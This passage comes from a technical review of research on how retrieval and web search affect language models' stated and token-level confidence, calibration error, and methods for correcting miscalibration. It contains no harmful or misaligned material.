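| OpenAI DeepResearch | yes | 42.9% | 9% | 52% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the definition of ECE. Mean confidence $\bar{c}$ cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE:

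$$\bar{c} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident in every confidence group, which is likely when the error is as large as 59%. DeepSeek-R1's mean confidence was therefore probably about 82% without search and at most 73% with it. This example doesn't show a rise in confidence. The model's calibration error rose because its accuracy fell by two thirds and its confidence fell much less.

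The comparison is also rough. Without search, the model was instructed to answer from its own knowledge. With search, people typed the questions into DeepSeek's consumer product, which searched only once per question. The grading instructions set confidence to 100% for any reply that did not state it. OpenAI's DeepResearch, which searches many times, had the lowest ECE of all the systems tested.

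These systems are now old, and by June 2026 GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had reported scores of 84.4% and 83.4% on the original BrowseComp. For *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 new questions that require Korean websites, and gave every agent the same search service and a limit of ten searches. GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% correctly, with a calibration error of 31.9%.

Three other agents used the same search service and each got about 30% of the questions right, but their calibration errors were 17.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), 27.1% (GLM-5.1) and 37.9% (GPT-5.4-mini). This suggests that calibration depends a lot on the model. The effect of search is unclear because no agent answered the questions without it.

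### Questions that stayed wrong

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that isolates confidence in wrong answers. The study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using the tool after reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for mathematics.

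Each cell shows the model's mean stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, followed by its accuracy on the whole question set.

| Tool and question set | Answering directly | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 0.879 / 15.5% | 0.901 / 34.3% | 0.948 / 43.1% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 / 18.7% | 0.911 / 22.4% | 0.967 / 27.4% |
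| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 / 12.2% | 0.915 / 4.4% | 0.868 / 18.2% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 / 15.7% | 0.904 / 5.8% | 0.879 / 19.8% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 / 63.4% | 0.913 / 48.6% | 0.890 / 77.0% |

On NQ, the model got 84.5% of questions wrong from memory but 56.9% after it was trained to search. Averaging only over questions it got wrong every time keeps the corrected answers from distorting the comparison.

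The design keeps the question the same, but the model might guess one wrong name from memory and find a different one in a search. A rise in confidence could therefore mean that the search strengthened an old error or that it supplied a new, more convincing one, though the user gets a more confident wrong answer in both cases.

The model was already extremely overconfident before it searched, with 88% confidence in these wrong answers on NQ and 86% on HotpotQA. Search and the training for it raised those figures to 95% and 97%, removing more than half of the remaining doubt on each dataset.

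Xuan and colleagues ran t-tests between the conditions and report that the results for search are significant "from direct prompting to RL-based tool-use" (RL is reinforcement learning). That covers the difference between the first and last columns, but does not clearly establish that the first step, from direct prompting to prompted search, is significant. That step matters most here because it adds search without changing the model. On NQ, it accounts for only 0.022 of the total rise of 0.069.

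The second step combines search with training. The training followed an earlier reinforcement learning method, Search-R1, which rewards correct answers in the required format and does not penalise confident errors. A model trained the same way to answer from memory might also have become more confident. Without that control, the study can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of training. However, confidence in wrong answers fell after training with the code interpreter, so reinforcement learning does not always raise confidence.

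Overall calibration probably improved even as confidence in these persistent errors rose. The trained agent's ECE on NQ was 0.528, while the untrained model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by around 0.72 when it answered from memory, assuming it was about as confident on other questions as on the ones in the table. The gap shrank because search made far more answers correct. But the trained agent's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of only 0.60 on both question sets.

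### Is it search, or the kind of question?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that tools that gather evidence, such as web search, inflate a model's confidence, while tools that check its work, such as code, can reduce it. But the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference may come from the subject, not just the tool.

The untrained model's fall in confidence with code is also hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect trouble with the tool. When prompted to use the interpreter, the model did worse on all three sets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 63.4% to 48.6%. After training, accuracy rose above the original level and confidence in persistent errors fell further, which is better evidence of a useful effect. Even then, the model was 87% to 89% confident in those errors, about as confident as it had been in its wrong factual answers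 before any search.

The study's search tool, adopted from Search-R1, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia rather than the live web. Xuan and colleagues later connected their search-trained agent to a live web search service and tested it on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions. Its accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 34.8% using the Wikipedia copy. At 76.2% accuracy, even an agent that was certain of every answer would be overconfident by only 24 points on average. With the Wikipedia copy, the agent's ECE was 0.61. If an agent is nearly always sure, how well calibrated it looks depends on how often its search tool finds the answer.

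The main experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but the three-way comparison included only the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper acknowledges that it does not show how the effect changes in larger models.

In *SMARTCAL*, an earlier study of larger models, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B to state their confidence at each step of a task in which they could use several tools. A model tended to repeat a fixed score, such as 80% whenever it used search. A score that depends only on whether the model searched cannot fall when the results are useless. But the paper mentions this pattern only in an appendix and does not report how often it occurred. The scores also measured confidence in the choice of tool at each step, not in the final answer, and the study did not compare them with scores for steps taken without tools.

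Shen and colleagues also give an example of how missing confidence scores can distort measured calibration. GPT-3.5 refused most PopQA questions and got only 6.4% right when asked for confidence scores. The analysis counted missing scores as zero, so the model's ECE was 0.010, which looks almost perfect. The BrowseComp-ZH grading rule would have counted them as 100%, making the model look extremely overconfident.

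### When search gets better or worse

If search raised confidence regardless of what it found, a better search engine would improve calibration mainly by making more answers right. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared search engines under controlled conditions in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and used 830 of the BrowseComp questions. Each agent answered the questions once with BM25 and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much stronger neural search model.

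| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% | 83.5% → 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% | 37.5% → 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% | 69.4% → 79.2% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% | 61.9% → 80.3% |

The arrows run from weak search to strong search, and the last column again adds accuracy to calibration error to give an upper limit on average confidence. Calibration error fell for seven of the nine agents and rose for two, o3 and Qwen3-32B. For a model as overconfident as GPT-4.1, the upper limit is probably close to the true average. If so, its confidence rose by about 7 points while its accuracy rose by 21. Its confidence was high with either search engine, but the stronger one narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

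More searching did not steadily inflate confidence either. With the stronger search engine, gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question on its lowest reasoning setting and 24 on its highest, and its calibration error fell from 36.3% to 27.8%. The larger gpt-oss-120B went from about 2 searches to 18, and its error hardly changed. The settings also change how long the model reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of searching.

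In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made search worse by translating most of the supporting documents into 11 other languages while keeping the 830 questions in English. This made the evidence harder to find and to use. In the version where each question's evidence was all in one language, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 15.2% and its calibration error rose from 42.5% to 57.5%. The upper limit on its mean confidence fell from 80.6% to 72.6%, an 8-point drop that was about a third as large as the drop in accuracy.

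Calibration error also rose for the other three agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adjusted best. Its accuracy fell by 22 points, but the limit on its confidence fell by 15 points, and its calibration error rose only from 11.9% to 19.4%. All four agents searched more often when the evidence was in another language, so they seem to have reacted to the missing evidence, but not enough. Similarly, GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell too little when Kim and colleagues gave it false text.

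### The same models with search on and off

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without web search. Comparisons between search engines can't show this difference because the agent has search in every condition. The models forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, at five points in each market's lifetime. They received the same prompt with and without search, so this comparison avoids the change of instructions that weakens several earlier ones.

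The study reports the Brier skill score, which compares a model's Brier score with that of the market price at the time:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A positive skill score means a model forecast more accurately than the market, and zero means it did equally well. If search mostly made models more confident in wrong outcomes, their skill scores would fall, because the Brier score squares each error.

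Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59. It helped most just before a market closed, when news reports could nearly settle the question. But it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and forecast time. It helped every model on macroeconomics and sports but hurt seven of the ten on politics.

The most striking case was GPT-5.2 on politics. Without search, it scored −0.005, almost matching the market. With search, it scored −0.484, meaning its average squared error was 48% larger than the market's. The skill score doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 became more confident in outcomes it already expected or switched to expecting wrong ones. Each subject had only 30 markets, and the results have no confidence intervals, so chance may explain much of one model's score on one subject.

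Search also greatly improved a model's estimates of how confident experts were in climate findings. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took statements that reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label as low, medium, high or very high confidence, hid the labels, and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. Search also reduced its overstatement of the experts' confidence from 0.066 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 3.

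This shows that search can give a model the information it needs to describe how certain a scientific claim is. It is weaker evidence about the model's confidence in its own answers, which the test did not measure. The hidden labels are also printed in public reports, so a search could have found the original sentence and its label. A model could then score well by copying the label, without weighing any evidence.

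### Scores that are too high but still useful

An agent can be far too confident and still be more confident when it is right. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *BrowseConf* with DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp. At a stated confidence of 90% to 94%, the better of the two was right only 53.3% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average (about 30% for DeepSeek) when it was above 95%.

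These scores are inaccurate as probabilities, but answers with higher scores are more likely to be right. A user who knows DeepSeek's record on similar questions can treat an answer at 70% as almost certainly wrong and one at 97% as more likely right than not. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same combination of inaccurate probabilities and useful ranking for other kinds of agent.

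Ou and colleagues used the ranking by making an agent start again whenever its confidence fell below a cutoff, up to ten times. On BrowseComp, this raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. For DeepSeek, retrying gave 41.3%, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer. They chose the cutoff on a different set of search questions, so the ranking was useful beyond those questions.

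The agents' prompt may have made the ranking look better than it would elsewhere. It required them to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. An agent that had found nothing could show this only by giving its guess a low score, and such guesses would naturally be wrong. If the agents had been free to decline, many of these easily spotted errors might have become refusals, leaving a harder set of answers to rank.

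Like a cutoff, a table that converts stated confidence to actual accuracy is reliable only for the questions and search tool used to set it. For GPT-4.1, a table made with the stronger search engine in BrowseComp-Plus would have overstated how often answers were right with the weaker one. Ranking answers by confidence is also of limited help among the most confident answers, where errors remain common and users are least likely to check.

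## Why would unhelpful text raise confidence?

Most experiments so far have measured how confidence changed without testing the cause. Researchers' explanations come partly from the discussion sections of their papers and partly from work on related effects, such as distraction. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and stated confidence may have different causes from token-level confidence.

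### A ready answer to copy

A passage may simply supply an answer for the model to copy. Suppose a model copies the passage's answer $a_p$ with probability $g$, and otherwise answers from memory, which gives that answer a probability of $m(a_p)$. Its total probability is then

$$P(a_p) = g + (1-g)\,m(a_p)$$

Suppose that memory gives Old Trafford a probability of 0.40 and Wembley 0.30, and that $g$ is 0.80. A passage naming Wembley raises its probability to 0.86, and one naming Old Trafford raises its probability to 0.88. In this simplified picture, token-level confidence measures how strongly the model copies and barely depends on whether the text is right. Confidence should rise when a passage contains a possible answer and hardly change when it doesn't.

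Researchers have found parts of models that do this kind of copying. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, using prompts that contradicted what a model had memorised about capital cities. Rescaling a single head changed 86% of the memorised answers to the city in the prompt. The roles of these heads are probably not fixed, because *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads changed roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

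The form of the sentence matters too. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models copied a false answer from a sentence that addressed the question directly (e.g. "According to records, ..."), but usually ignored one in a vague, unrelated sentence. This difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because the experimenters instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, and kept only questions on which the models copied the false answer from the direct sentence.

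Farahani and colleagues then pushed the models' internal states towards copying or towards memory. The push towards copying needed a tenth of the strength and worked in more places, so they call copying easier to induce. At the best layer, though, it produced the false answer on 34% of PopQA questions in Gemma2-2B, while the stronger push towards memory restored the true answer on 66%.

Other research links copying to certainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons", which change how widely a model spreads probability across the possible next words but hardly change their ranking. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) switched these neurons off while models completed prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Copying increased, so the neurons normally reduce it.

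The effect was small, however. When Phi-1.5 had given neither the memorised answer nor the one in the prompt, it switched to the prompt's answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the experimenters switched off random neurons instead. When it had answered from memory, it switched 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.2%. Tighidet and colleagues counted changed answers but did not report the model's confidence in them.

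Copying therefore has good support as a mechanism, but none of these studies tested it as the cause of higher confidence in wrong answers. It also fits some earlier results poorly. Soudani and colleagues found that agreement across samples rose when the model was given a random Wikipedia passage, which would seldom contain a plausible answer to the question.

### A search that never comes back empty

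Xuan and colleagues propose a different explanation for why search agents become more confident. A web search nearly always returns something, even if it is useless, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. Without an error, an agent may treat getting results as evidence that its answer is right.

Under Bayes' rule, a model should not treat getting search results as it would treat a program running without error. Suppose that right programs always run and wrong ones crash 30% of the time. A run without error then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and should raise the model's confidence from 0.50 to 0.59. A search that returns text whether or not the answer is right has a ratio of 1, so the fact that it returned text should not change the model's confidence.

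If missing feedback is the cause, agents should become less confident when a search tool reports its own failures, but Xuan and colleagues did not test this. Other results suggest that the feedback is weak rather than missing, because models can get some from the text itself. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually stated lower confidence after reading irrelevant text, and agents searching documents in other languages seem to have become somewhat less confident as their accuracy fell.

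Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an agent treats the act of searching as "due diligence". If so, the same passages should raise confidence more when the model has searched for them than when a user has pasted them in. None of the studies covered here compared the two. The closest hint is Shen and colleagues' observation that models tended to repeat a fixed confidence score whenever they used search. However, gpt-oss-20B became better calibrated when it searched 24 times per question instead of twice. This counts against the suggestion, although higher accuracy could have hidden some unjustified confidence.

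### Overlapping words or an offered answer?

Finally, Xuan and colleagues suggest that agents mistake shared words for support. A passage about Manchester United's early years would then raise confidence in any answer about their stadium, because it repeatedly mentions the club.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, provide the best evidence on which passages mislead, though they did not measure confidence in an answer. They gave a model a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that lacked the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain one. The distracting effect is the probability that it would do anything else:

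$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

This score, like a count of refusals, depends on the model's threshold for answering as well as its confidence. Without a closed-book baseline, it can rank passages but cannot show that any of them inflated confidence.

Across seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, passages that a search engine ranked higher were more distracting, and reordering the results with a second model made the top passages even more so. Amiraz and colleagues argue that text which misleads the search system also tends to mislead the model reading it. The finding is consistent with overlap misleading the model, but also with the model copying from the passage, because a highly ranked passage is more likely to contain something that looks like an answer.

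Passages written for the experiment separate the two ideas better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four kinds:

- *Related topic*: for a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, the birth date of his son.
- *Hypothetical*: a situation in which the answer would be different.
- *Negation*: a wrong answer that the passage says is wrong.
- *Modal statement*: a wrong answer with a warning that it may not be true.

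The related-topic passages shared the question's subject but were the least distracting of the four. The modal statements were the most distracting on average. Offering an answer therefore seems to matter more than sharing the question's subject, even when the passage casts doubt on that answer. In one example, a passage described the belief that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as "not actually correct". Falcon-3-3B still answered with that film, although the prompt also contained a gold passage naming *Honeysuckle Rose*.

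To test whether the score predicted errors, Amiraz and colleagues put distracting passages beside gold ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on NQ was 80.6% with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added, and 73.9% with a strongly distracting one. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 fell by a similar amount, from 81.1% to 75.2%. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were also more confident in the extra errors.

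### More text, or less checking?

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence they saw with irrelevant passages to "information expansion", meaning that a model treats more text as more evidence. They inferred this from higher average confidence and did not test it separately. If the explanation is right, pure filler should raise confidence, and longer filler should raise it more.

*Reasoning Shift* comes closest to testing this. The researchers took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and cut off the last 64 tokens. They put text from Shakespeare's plays before the problem and asked the model how confident it was in its partial solution. They also let the model continue from nearly finished reasoning to see whether it would check its work.

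| | No filler | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the top confidence category, in words | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Chose the top score, 99 out of 99 | 85.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Chose the top category halfway through the reasoning | 38.0% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| Finished reasoning within 64 tokens | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Wrote "But" in those tokens | 46% | 38% | 20% |

In each confidence row, the model rated the same reasoning in every column. Longer filler had a larger effect, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts.

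Qwen's average confidence rose only slightly. It nearly always chose one of the top two categories, which cover 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, so increasing the share of top-category choices from 62% to 90% raises the average by only about 0.03. In the numerical version, it typically chose between 98 and 99, and the average rose by less than 0.001. The study did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary retrieved passages are also much shorter than 16,000 tokens.

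The model probably didn't treat Shakespeare as evidence. When its reasoning mentioned the plays at all, it dismissed them as irrelevant and went back to the problem. But with filler in the prompt, the model checked its work less. It stopped sooner and wrote fewer of the words that introduce a second look, such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe". Higher confidence may have reduced checking, or something else may have caused both changes. *Reasoning Shift* does not explain what happens inside the model.

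The topic of the added text made little difference to this shortening. When the experimenters replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on olympiad problems averaged 11,055 tokens, against 11,876 with Shakespeare and 24,180 with no extra text. Accuracy was 63.5%, 64.0% and 73.8% respectively. This suggests that the shortening depends on the amount of text rather than its relevance, but the experimenters did not measure confidence in this comparison.

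Filler before a mathematics problem also differs from an irrelevant passage after a search. The prompt labelled the Shakespeare text "Old data", so nothing indicated that it would help with the problem. An irrelevant search result is a sign that the search failed, which may lower the model's confidence by more than the extra text raises it. This is perhaps what happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### What training rewards

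A model that developers reward only for right answers has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. If it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ whether it states 50% or 99%. Subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the squared error changes this. With stated confidence $q$, the expected reward becomes

$$p - \lambda\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

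which is highest when $q = p$.

Xuan and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training search agents with the same search tool but two different rewards. One reward covered only correctness and format, and the other added a term for stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B on NQ, ECE was 0.528 with the first reward and 0.303 with the second, while accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 45.5%. ECE also fell in the two other models they trained. The reward therefore affects calibration, but these results do not show that rewarding correctness alone caused the overconfidence, because Qwen2.5-3B was already overconfident before any search training.

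Training data could also be a cause, if models mostly learn from prompts whose contents are useful. *Reasoning Shift* offers some indirect evidence. Among four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened the reasoning of all three trained to reason at length, but lengthened the answers of the ordinary instruction-following version. The experimenters then trained one of the reasoning versions further, on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of filler cut its average reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, the same amount cut it only from 2,869 to 2,806. Filler still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the extra training.

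Amiraz and colleagues found that training on strongly distracting passages also helped. When none of the passages contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.8% of NQ questions correctly without extra training, 21.0% after training on ordinary search results and 32.0% after training on the hardest distractors. Neither experiment measured whether the training changed confidence.

Models may also learn to state high confidence by default. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two 3-billion-parameter models that answered questions without passages and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and traced how this changed its preference for high scores. They focused on cases where the right answer lowered that preference, so the results describe the models when their confidence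 was most misplaced.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections in each network, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high scores. Mostly the same components mattered across different question sets, and they responded to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage may strengthen this preference, but they did not compare models before and after that training. A default toward high scores would better explain why stated confidence doesn't fall after a false passage than why it rises after an irrelevant one.

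### When only accuracy falls

Passages can also worsen calibration without raising confidence, by making a model less accurate. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, measured the accuracy of six open models on TriviaQA with different kinds of text. Four of them are shown here.

| | No text | Gold | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 57.9% | 35.8% |
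| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 90.6% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

If Llama 3's mean confidence had stayed at 0.80, it would have exceeded accuracy by 0.09 with no text, 0.22 with irrelevant text and 0.44 with false text. The gap would have grown only because accuracy fell, which is probably most of what happened when Liu and colleagues added false passages to gold ones.

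Falling accuracy can raise mean confidence on wrong answers even if the model's confidence on every question stays the same. In the closed-book column of the first section's worked example, if distraction made 10 of the 40 right answers wrong but left their confidence at 0.75, the mean over wrong answers would rise from 0.50 to 0.54.

If falling accuracy were the whole explanation, confidence would not rise on questions that the model gets wrong in every condition. But it did rise on these questions for Xuan and colleagues' search agents and, by most measures, for Soudani and colleagues' Llama2.

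### Do alternative answers make a model less sure?

If a model tends to favor an answer it is shown, showing it several might lower its confidence. People become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested whether the same is true of nine language models. Each model answered questions first without options, then by choosing from four, one right and three plausible but wrong. With options, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 25 of the 27 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on the hard SimpleQA questions, it dropped from 0.450 to 0.037.

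However, the options always included the right answer, and the prompt stated this. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% without options to 73% with them. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose by 39 points and ECE fell by 43 points. The upper limit on its mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. If the model was overconfident throughout, about nine tenths of the fall in ECE came from better answers and the rest from lower confidence.

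The two exceptions were on the easier TriviaQA questions, where ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4-turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions they already found easy. The options also nearly eliminated refusals. Gemma 2 9B left 33% of SimpleQA questions unanswered without options and 2% with them.

These results are consistent with the evidence that false passages mislead. In a list of options, wrong answers appear as alternatives to one that is guaranteed to be right, whereas a false passage presents a wrong answer as fact, with no such guarantee. A list that sometimes contained only wrong answers, with no promise of a right one, would be closer to retrieval.

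### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would take questions that a model gets wrong closed-book and measure the model's confidence in the same wrong answer after different texts. The instruction would be the same for every text and for a baseline with no text. Three of the texts would be equally long: filler, an on-topic passage that names no possible answer, and a passage that mentions and rejects the model's wrong answer. The fourth would be a short message that the search found nothing.

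| If the cause is | Filler | On-topic, no answer | Wrong answer rejected | "No results" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | same | same | up | same |
| Missing negative feedback | up | up | up | down |
| Searching as diligence | up | up | up | up |
| Overlapping words | same | up | up | same |
| Amount of text | up | up | up | same |
| Falling accuracy alone | same | same | same | same |

A passage that rejects an answer is a more informative test than one that asserts it, because a sensible reader might become more confident after an assertion but should become less confident after a rejection. Presenting the same texts as a user's notes instead of search results would test the diligence explanation a second way, and varying their length would give a second test of whether the amount of text raises confidence.

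The experiment would need all three measures of confidence, since copying could raise token-level confidence while a habit of giving high scores raises stated confidence. It would also need to record accuracy when the model generates a new answer, because keeping the answer fixed hides any new errors that the text causes. Researchers could test the role of training by repeating the experiment on successive versions of one model, such as the Olmo 3 versions in *Reasoning Shift*, to see at which stage the rise in confidence first appears.

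## Can confidence be corrected without retraining the model?

The same confidence score can correspond to a different accuracy once a developer adds retrieval, so a cutoff chosen on closed-book answers may stop working. In an invented example, a company lets a model send answers to customers without review if its confidence is at least 0.80. In a closed-book test of 200 questions, 100 answers meet this cutoff, and 90 of those are right. The company then adds a search engine and repeats the test.

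| Answers at 0.80 or above | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| With passages, total | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| With passages, search went well | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| With passages, search went badly | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The system now sends 30 more right answers, but also 40 wrong ones instead of 10. Raising the cutoff helps only if the wrong answers have lower confidence. If confidence is about 0.90 after both good and bad searches, any cutoff will accept or reject both groups of answers. A new cutoff would also depend on how often the search goes well. If 100 of the 160 answers followed a bad search, only 61% would be right.

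Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant chosen using questions with known answers. This can bring average confidence into line with average accuracy, but it lowers confidence after good searches as well as bad ones. Liu and colleagues note that such adjustments often depend on the model and question set used to tune them. Zhou and colleagues see a similar weakness in systems that use an uncertainty threshold to decide when to search, because the threshold stays fixed while the available knowledge changes as passages arrive.

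Most of the methods below therefore add some information about the passages to the model's own confidence.

### Checking the answer against the passages

Soudani and colleagues used their five axioms to design a correction for uncertainty scores. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question closed-book and again with the passages.
2. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the closed-book answer implies the new one, which gives a similarity score $E$ from 0 to 1.
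3. A checking model scores how well the passages support the old answer ($S_{\text{old}}$) and the new one ($S_{\text{new}}$), also from 0 to 1.
4. The system multiplies the uncertainty of the new answer by a factor that depends on these three scores.

The best checking model was MiniCheck, which other researchers had trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights with 300 validation questions from each question set, looking for values that satisfied more axioms and raised AUROC. With MiniCheck, the same weights worked best on all three sets:

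$$\text{factor} = 1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,S_{\text{old}} - 0.90\,S_{\text{new}}$$

If every score is exactly 0 or 1, the factors are as follows.

| Old answer | New answer | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| supported | the same | 0.20 |
| unsupported | different, supported | 0.30 |
| supported | different, unsupported | 1.15 |
| unsupported | the same | 1.15 |
| unsupported | different, unsupported | 1.20 |

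The factor depends almost entirely on support for the new answer. The closed-book answer, which requires an extra call to the model, can change the factor by at most 0.10.

The correction improved AUROC for all four uncertainty measures in the paper's main comparison, which used Llama2-chat and passages from Contriever.

| | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.638 → 0.725 |
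| Predictive entropy | 0.649 → 0.699 | 0.682 → 0.719 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
| Distinct answers | 0.639 → 0.736 | 0.700 → 0.783 | 0.624 → 0.722 |
| Eccentricity | 0.636 → 0.718 | 0.682 → 0.749 | 0.621 → 0.714 |

The gains depend on the quality of the checker. Replacing MiniCheck with a general-purpose classifier shrank the gains for semantic entropy to between 0.01 and 0.04. A third version, which measured how much the passages changed the model's word probabilities, made semantic entropy slightly worse on all three sets. This is unsurprising because a passage can change a model's predictions without supporting its answer. The comparison does not include MiniCheck's support score alone, so it is unclear how much the model's own uncertainty contributes.

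A better ranking did not always mean more doubt about wrong answers. On 73 PopQA questions, Llama2 gave the same wrong answer before and after retrieval. Semantic entropy rose, as it should, on 23 of them, and the correction did not change that number. On the 131 questions where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, entropy rose on 38 without the correction and on 54 with it.

One reason is that the factors above 1 are small. Retrieval had cut average semantic entropy on those 131 questions from 4.19 to 3.41, and multiplying 3.41 by 1.15 gives only 3.92. Doubling every factor would give 7.84 and leave AUROC unchanged, because the scores would stay in the same order. Uncertainty about well-supported answers would still fall, with the average for answers that were right with and without retrieval going from 3.79 closed-book to about 1.26. So a simple change could fix the level of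 the scores, but not the cases where the checker wrongly finds support.

False passages are harder to correct for because the correction inherits the axioms' assumption that passages are true. If a model wrongly answers "Wembley" closed-book and an invented news item also names Wembley, the correction multiplies the model's uncertainty by 0.20, the same factor as for a right answer backed by a gold passage. If the news item changes the model's answer from Old Trafford, which is correct, to Wembley, the factor is 0.30. If the model keeps Old Trafford, the factor is 1.15. Starting from equal uncertainty, the wrong answer would end up with about a quarter of the right answer's uncertainty.

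The formula also treats an irrelevant passage like one that contradicts the answer, since neither supports it. If the answer doesn't change, the formula multiplies the uncertainty score by 1.15, although the axiom for irrelevant passages calls for no change. This unintended increase might help. A random passage lowered Llama2's predictive entropy on PopQA from 1.29 to 1.11, and a factor of 1.15 would bring it back to 1.28. The same factor would raise the soft count of distinct answers only from 2.28 to 2.62, far below the closed-book 4.25. Soudani and colleagues did not test the correction on irrelevant passages, reasoning that search engines tend to return relevant ones.

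### A different cutoff for insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues leave the model's confidence as it is and change the rule for acting on it. They combine the model's estimate that its answer is right, $c$, with a label $s$, which is 1 if the passages give sufficient context and 0 if they don't. A logistic regression, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, converts the two into a probability of error:

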